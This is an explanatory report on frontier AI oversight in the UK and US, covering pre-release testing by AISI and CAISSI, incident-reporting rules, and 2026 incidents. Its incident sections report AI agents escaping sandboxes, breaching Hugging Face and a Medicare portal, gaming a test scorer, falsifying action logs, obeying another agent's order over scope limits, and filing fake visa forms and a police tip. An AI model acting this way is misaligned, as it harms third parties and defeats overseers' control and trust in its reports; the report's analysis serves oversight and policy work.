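# Regulating frontier AI in the UK and the US after the 2026 model incidents: testing before release and incident reporting

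## Who oversees frontier AI in the UK and the US

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Neither the British government nor the US federal government has a regulator for such models. Each has an institute that examines new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release (pre-deployment testing), but only with the developers' consent. The only duties to report AI incidents in force in either country come from US states, California first among them.

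Incidents involving AI agents strained these arrangements in 2026. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), described agents that had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards". Governments often learned of such events late, and from the companies themselves. Since then, the dispute has been about who may test or stop a model and what a company must disclose when something goes wrong.

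### Models, agents and sandboxes

Frontier models are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and summarise a contract. To decide which models are capable enough to regulate, lawmakers have mostly looked at the amount of computing used to train them. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, a threshold that President Joe Biden had already used in a 2023 order. The threshold is easy to apply because developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. However, it is only a proxy for capability, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing.

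The federal government chose a different measure in June 2026. Under an executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, will judge new models against a secret benchmark, as Heise reported in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. This comes closer to measuring what a model can do. Because developers cannot see the benchmark, companies in the scheme may ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to count.

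An agent is a model equipped with tools that let it carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The model receives a goal and writes an action, such as a command for a computer's terminal. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, and the model then writes its next action. This loop can go on for hours. How much harm an agent can do depends on the model's ability and the reach of its tools. An agent without passwords or a network connection can do little beyond the machine it runs on.

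Developers therefore test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where mistakes should do no harm. For a hacking test, a developer might set up dummy machines with known weaknesses, start the agent on a neighbouring machine and see whether it gets in. Firewall rules should keep all its traffic inside the sandbox, but the isolation depends on how the sandbox is configured. Many tasks need some route to the outside, if only to download software, and an agent that tries many ways of reaching its goal may come across that route.

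Testers run many of these tests with some of the model's safeguards switched off so that they can find the upper limit of what it can do. A released model has usually been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters check for suspicious exchanges. If a tester asks such a model to attack a server, it will probably refuse, and the tester won't learn whether it could have succeeded. That ability matters because users find phrasings that get around refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the model) can train the refusals away.

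The drawback is that the least restrained version of a new model runs during testing, when little except the sandbox contains it and no rule about release applies yet. Such rules also don't cover internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model inside the company, often before any release.

### How the two institutes came about

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute the same month. The US announced its own AI Safety Institute at the summit and, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

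In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that, despite the Bletchley agreement, the British institute had failed to get access to some developers' models, as Rowe recounts in *MPs on AI*. The committee could only call on the next government to identify any company that had refused.

Days before the summit, Joe Biden signed an executive order that required US developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The US institute remained, but it could then rely only on its agreements with companies.

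The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as TechSpot reported in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). These name changes did not give either institute the power to compel anyone.

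Federal policy had already begun to shift by then. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes the order as on its face a cybersecurity measure. The order also set up the scheme for frontier models in which the NSA applies its benchmark. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, called it a notable departure for an administration that had otherwise favoured deregulation.

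### The British bodies

AISI tests models, studies their risks and builds tools for other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Only legislation could give it that power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. AISI can report its findings to the developer and ministers but has no authority to do more.

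The AI Security Institute (AISI) used to be part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its website still says it is. Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT on 22 July 2026, and the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that AISI and responsibility for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. In September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, had become its vice-chair. AISI is now closer to the prime minister, but it still has no legal powers over developers.

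DSIT's science and innovation work moved to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and its telecoms and online safety work is now with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A new AI Taskforce next to the prime minister's office leads overall strategy.

Parliament oversees all this through select committees, cross-party groups of MPs who each follow one department. A committee can call witnesses, demand documents and publish recommendations. By convention the government replies, usually within two months, but it need not accept the recommendations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its AI report on 18 November 2026. It identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. The committee formally shadows the business department,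 but its most detailed criticism concerns an institute that answers to a different department.

### The American bodies

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's page on the centre, it is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its remit also includes helping to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which makes it partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

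By June 2026 the centre had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered testing before and after release, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

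The Department of Commerce also has a stronger power, export control. It can require a company to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad or, in some cases, before giving foreign nationals access to it, and violations carry penalties. Congress wrote those rules for trade and national security purposes, and they contain no procedure for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

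The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. On 15 October they commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers and adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The period ends in mid-February 2027.

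The task force has told companies that it will not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Michael is to build a system for reporting them, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The same meeting did not cover new laws or rules. A presidential task force cannot fine a company on its own authority, so the warning matters only to the extent that task force members can act through the agencies they run or that companies fear losing the government's goodwill.

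California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles earthquakes, floods and wildfires, also receives reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53. The law uses that term for the events that a frontier developer must disclose. The office does not approve models before release, and the power to seek penalties in court belongs to the state's attorney general.

### What makes a rule binding

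A voluntary commitment is a promise with no built-in penalty for breaking it. One example is the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, which AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot found no mention of consequences for companies that fell short, and signatories can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Such promises can still have legal force, because the FTC can pursue a company for deceiving consumers, but this enforces safety tests only indirectly. Technical guidance is also voluntary, including the practices for incident readiness and response that NIST has published through CAISSI.

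An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where a statute already gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supply for national defence. Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not try to bind companies. Its section on frontier models gives instructions to the Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments. Developers need not submit anything, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation explains in its brief on the order (2026). Heise calls the companies "voluntold", with some justification, because a firm that wants federal contracts or export licences may find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

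State and federal laws bind companies directly. A state legislature can impose duties and fines on companies that do business in its state. Every large American developer operates in California, so a California law reaches nearly all of them. A federal law must pass both houses of Congress and normally needs the president's signature. It applies nationwide and can override state law, which an executive order cannot do by itself. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that requires developers to submit frontier models for testing or to report AI incidents.

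In the UK the equivalent is an Act of Parliament, which can create a regulator, duties and criminal offences. An Act often leaves the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make later under powers in the Act. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on AI security incidents, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Tabling the amendment does not itself create any duties. Even with an Act in place, British regulators would struggle to enforce orders abroad, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

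The table gives the position in December 2026. California has its own row because its duties come from state law.

| Jurisdiction | Government testing before release | Reporting of AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Voluntary, by agreement with AISI | Voluntary; no duty specific to AI |
| US, federal | Voluntary, through CAISSI's agreements and the June 2026 order | Voluntary, though the Super Intelligence Force expects prompt notice |
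| US, California | Not required | Required for critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services |

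## The 2026 incidents and how governments learned of them

Between May and August 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took actions during training and testing that nobody had asked for. They broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an Australian government portal and the systems of several other organisations. They also filed visa applications with the US State Department and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. In some cases, the government concerned did not learn of the incident for months.

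Some incidents are much better documented than others. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published a long report on the Hugging Face incident, and the Australian government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its portal. Most of the detail on the Google and Anthropic incidents comes from press reports of what the companies or the police confirmed.

### What OpenAI was testing

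Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it in July 2026 were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, the test measures whether a model can find security flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. In each task, the agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof.

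As is common in such tests, OpenAI had switched off its products' filters. The sandboxes should have cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but the agents could install software through a shared internal service that had its own internet connection.

The attack involved two models. One was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, though here it ran with fewer safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. A test before public release would never have covered that model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research,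 an AI safety group, and agreed the dates and questions with OpenAI.

Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR cites the test creators' estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be breached through the specified flaw. The agents rarely gave up on such tasks. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to try methods outside the rules. It also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among the 198 unsolved ones.

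### Warning signs from May onwards

Agents first got around these limits during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the shared software service, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board.

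Around that date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents getting online against the rules. But OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, that the leaders who handled a security incident in early July still didn't know about the board or its significance.

Another warning came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator control of the software service, when a monitoring tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

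On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. Responders looking into the outage found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route they had identified. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. The alert of 27 June is the hardest to explain, because responders had by then connected the message board with the test that later produced the attack. Detection had worked, at least in part, but people mishandled the result. In line with this reading, OpenAI is writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

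OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

### The attack and its discovery

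By 8 July agents were back online and had set up a new message board. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at the time. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the board over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents divided up the work. One took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little of their computing budget left, or set up "lanes" so that agents would not get in each other's way. But some agents ignored requests to pause or interfered with each other's efforts.

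On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next day agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. In total they ran code on 41 servers, took credentials for systems including the company's internal messaging platform, and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base.

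OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not know about it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Agents running on a third model, also internal, were attacking OpenAI's own systems with material that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its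 agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI took eight days from the first break-in to notice anything, and it noticed because agents had also attacked OpenAI itself. It informed the victim within hours of making the connection. Agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alert.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents tried hard to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the new board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They held back from using this method because the paper on ExploitGym describes a second check, on whether an agent obtained its flag through the specified flaw. From then on, much of the activity on the board was about how to deceive the scoring program.

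METR concludes that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this program worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, which it calls "a primary driver", though it also describes agents trying to work out the scoring. On either account the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check and the agents could have handed in the flags they had calculated.

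Many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." But METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. Some refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". According to the explainer site *The Hugging Face Incident*, at least three agents considered warning humans, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

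Messages from other agents could override such doubts. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first ran the code as if someone in authority had approved it. Agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the group.

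At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified entries. In the cases METR saw, the stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. The counts are approximate because METR had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

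### The Medicare statistics portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. The best account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, tasked with researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. Early on 19 June, it then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

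The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs. It informed Services Australia on 10 September, in an email about a "security vulnerability" sent at 2.42 am to the agency's public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia's security staff found the email in a routine check about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

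*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government publicly revealed the breach on or around 24 September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. The same article says three other government systems were "potentially compromised", whereas the breach of the portal was confirmed.

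OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but some arose inside the Australian government. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have treated the matter as one for national authorities, and an agency that receives a tip about a software flaw has no particular reason to alert the prime minister. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

### Break-ins during tests by an outside firm

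Developers often pay specialist firms to test their models. One such firm, Irregular, was running a hacking exercise with Google's Gemini models in May 2026 when the models got onto the open internet and broke into the servers of three companies. Gemini reportedly took no information. The Wall Street Journal reported the incident in September, and Google confirmed it (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

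Kerns considers the case human error, and Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, likewise attributes it to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) emphasizes that Google stayed silent for about four months. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, points out that by then Google was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed such a lapse.

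Anthropic had made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Fortune (2026) reported that, after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic rechecked its own hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained access to production systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online and found six that were affected, or about one in 23,500. Developers carry out so many runs that even events this rare can be expected.

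It is less clear whether anyone could have caught these cases sooner. A letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asks whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular noticed anything odd before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic, and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the logs. The letter notes that members of Congress first asked about odd activity on 10 August and that Anthropic did not answer that question.

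A badly configured sandbox explains how a model reaches the internet, but it does not fully explain why the model then attacks a real company. A model in a hacking exercise has been told to break into systems, and it may assume that anything it can reach is part of the exercise. If so, these break-ins differ from the one at Hugging Face, where agents wrote that they were outside the scope of their task but continued anyway.

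### Visa forms and a false police tip

In the incidents that Anthropic reported in October, its agents sent submissions that were not genuine to public government websites. They otherwise used the websites much as a member of the public would, and the incidents involved no hacking of the kind described above.

Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that all were incomplete and that the agents turned to the real site after practice versions failed to load. The department had not processed any of the applications when Anthropic found them, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026).

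On 18 July a different Anthropic model sent a made-up report about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police tip site. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that both the police and the company have confirmed this. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, which does not seem to have diverted police resources. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's review also found attempts to use property maps and other government services without authorisation or payment.

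Anthropic told US officials about the breaches in early October, and the news came out on 9 October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) directly connects the disclosure to the White House's demand that companies report such events.

These cases did little harm, but they are awkward for anyone designing a reporting rule because they would not have set off a security alarm at the agencies involved. A false tip or an incomplete form looks like the ones people send every day, so the State Department and the Philadelphia police depended on Anthropic to tell them about the incidents.

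### How long each disclosure took

In the table, the Hugging Face dates are in Coordinated Universal Time and the Medicare dates are in eastern Australian time. A dash means there is no firm date.

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Event to notice | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 10 days |
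| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 24 September | 83 days | About 97 days |
| Google: three companies | May | – | – | By 19 September | – | About 4 months |
| Anthropic: three organisations | At least one in June | 21–30 July | – | 30 July | – | 1–2 months for the June case |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May (1) and August (19) | By early October | Early October | 9 October | 4–5 months for the first, 1–2 months for the rest | 4–5 months for the first, 1–2 months for the rest |
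| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | After 18 September | By 9 October | 9 October | Up to 83 days | 83 days |

The delay was by far the shortest in the Hugging Face case, but there the victim had already noticed the attack and gone public, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. In the other cases, the people affected apparently knew nothing, and the delays lasted weeks or months.

Each delay includes the time before the developer noticed and the time it then took to tell anyone. For the Medicare portal, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least another 29 days passed before it wrote to Services Australia. For the police tip, more than two months passed before Anthropic noticed, and then at most three weeks passed before the public statement.

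A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. It would have helped a lot with Medicare but little with the police tip. Discovering incidents sooner requires monitoring agents while they are running. Several of these incidents surfaced only because a company went back through old records, and Anthropic began its review of hacking tests only after OpenAI's disclosure. There may well be others that nobody has looked for. Whether any of the events in the table was legally reportable depends on how each state's law defines a critical safety incident.

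### Cheating or loss of control

Press reports often described OpenAI's agents as having gone rogue, and some got basic facts wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*, published before either full report, said that "two" agents had gone rogue. The later record shows that two models and about 700 agents were involved. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that OpenAI had asked METR to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later.

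Experts who object to the word "rogue" argue that the agents were still pursuing their assigned task and were cheating at it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means finding a way to score well without doing what the test is meant to measure. The problem is old, and OpenAI says that all current frontier language models show it. On this view, the cheating in July was unusual for how far it went, which had a lot to do with impossible tasks, very long runs and missing safeguards. OpenAI has some evidence for this. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

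Others see the attack as a loss of control, or at least a preview of one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, speaks only for herself and calls it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. It evidently considers this consistent with its reward-hacking explanation.

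The disagreement is partly about what "losing control" means. If it means that a model has its own aims and works against the people in charge of it, the published evidence does not show that. The agents' deceptions were aimed at a scoring program, and OpenAI could still shut the agents down. It began to stop the runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. But if losing control means that a developer cannot keep its agents within the limits it has set and does not know what they are doing, OpenAI had lost control of these agents for at least the five days from 8 to 13 July. Even after the alert, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters before OpenAI shut them down.

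Some of METR's and OpenAI's findings are also hard to explain as ordinary cheating. An agent pursuing only a high score has no reason to sacrifice its own attempt to benefit others, or to take orders from a stranger on a message board. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. OpenAI thinks that training models to work in teams encouraged them to seek each other out. That would make the behaviour a side effect of something developers want, and so harder to remove than a single flaw in a test.

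METR says that agents from other companies have reportedly improvised similar message boards, and cites an incident report from AISI. Nobody has established how much further the agents in the July incident would have gone. METR's agreed questions did not include whether those agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

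## What testing before release can and cannot show

Government testers mostly measure what a new model could do if a user pushed it, such as breaking into a network or helping someone make a pathogen. The incidents of 2026 raised a different worry, about what models do without being asked. Tests before release are good evidence of what the public could do with a model, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave inside the company that built it.

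### How a government test works

The developer first gives the institute access to a version of the model that customers don't have yet. The weights usually stay on the company's servers, and testers send requests over a connection much like the one customers will use. Testers want to try the model with its filters off, and also as customers will get it, to see how well the safeguards hold. A company can refuse access. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

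Testers' access to a model before release can be short. AISI ran its hardest hacking test on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI launched the model within about a week.

Testing methods depend on the type of harm. Testers use indirect measures of whether a model helps with chemical or biological weapons, because having someone make one would be unsafe. They ask the model questions that specialists find hard, have it troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, or compare how novices manage a harmless procedure with and without its help. To test autonomy, they give an agent long tasks to complete alone, including some that would matter if it got out of control, such as copying itself to another machine. To test safeguards, specialists try to get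 the model to answer forbidden requests and record how long it takes.

Hacking tests give the clearest results, because software can check whether an attack worked. The AI Security Institute (AISI) started with capture-the-flag puzzles, the same kind of task as those in ExploitGym. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that such puzzles are small and unrealistic, and show little about defenders who monitor a network. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker has to get through step by step after gaining a first foothold. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

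Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. Besides switching off filters, they give the agent suitable tools, several attempts and plenty of computing power. Models usually get further on a range with more computing power, so a test that allows little makes a model look weaker than it would be if used by someone willing to pay for more.

The findings go to the developer, who may fix weaknesses before launch. Kanishka Narayan described this as AISI's role when he gave evidence as AI minister in February 2026, and said that British regulators mostly check compliance after release (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The public sees only some of the results, sometimes after the model's release. AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after customers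 got the model.

### Results from 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI considers gains in hacking ability increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. If so, a developer may build a model that can hack without intending to, and testers cannot choose which models to check by their intended purpose.

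AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence body, reviewed the design. The Last Ones represents a small company with weak defences. For Zero Energy, the designers followed many recommended security practices and did not plant an attack route (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI has so far reported results for three OpenAI models and expects to test other developers' models later.

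| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, which headlines reported as OpenAI's models beating the test in five hours. The medians are more informative and still striking. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that it had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

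This result doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into any company. The filters were off, and nobody was monitoring the simulated network or trying to force the model out. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that an error in the set-up also gave the model a head start. The error made the test easier than its designers intended, but not unrealistic, because real networks contain mistakes too.

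Other evidence supports AISI's findings. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for hacking, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. A government test is useful even when it agrees with the developer, because customers and ministers would otherwise have only the company's word.

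Governments can also test models from companies that have made no agreement with them, provided they can get hold of the models. AISI gave 70 hacking tasks to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to The Decoder, AISI found that they matched the leading closed models of four to five months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months at the start of 2025. The models were further behind on cyber ranges, where an agent has to keep a long attack going.

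The terms of access to a model can affect test results, as they did in a government evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to TechInformed, the agencies could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, so their overall estimate of its ability was less certain. Kimi K3 took full control of the target in none of 41 tasks on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average, but they ran without their usual filters. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot has since released the weights, so it cannot recall the model if later tests find a problem.

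### What a test can miss

Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that solves a cyber range in 12 runs out of 12 very probably has a success rate of at least 78% on that range (the lower limit at 95% confidence). But if a model can break into a network only once in 50 attempts on average, ten test runs will all fail about 82% of the time, and the testers may conclude that it lacks the ability. An attacker who uses the same model for a few hundred attempts will almost certainly break in at least once.

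GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The comparison is loose, because in the break-in it had help from hundreds of agents running on the other model. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from its failure on Zero Energy that it posed little danger to a real company.

Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. When Anthropic searched its old hacking tests, it found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. At that frequency, a government institute that ran 1,000 similar tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing even one break-in, and it would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. No institute can do that many in a few days for each new model, but a developer does that many anyway and could monitor them.

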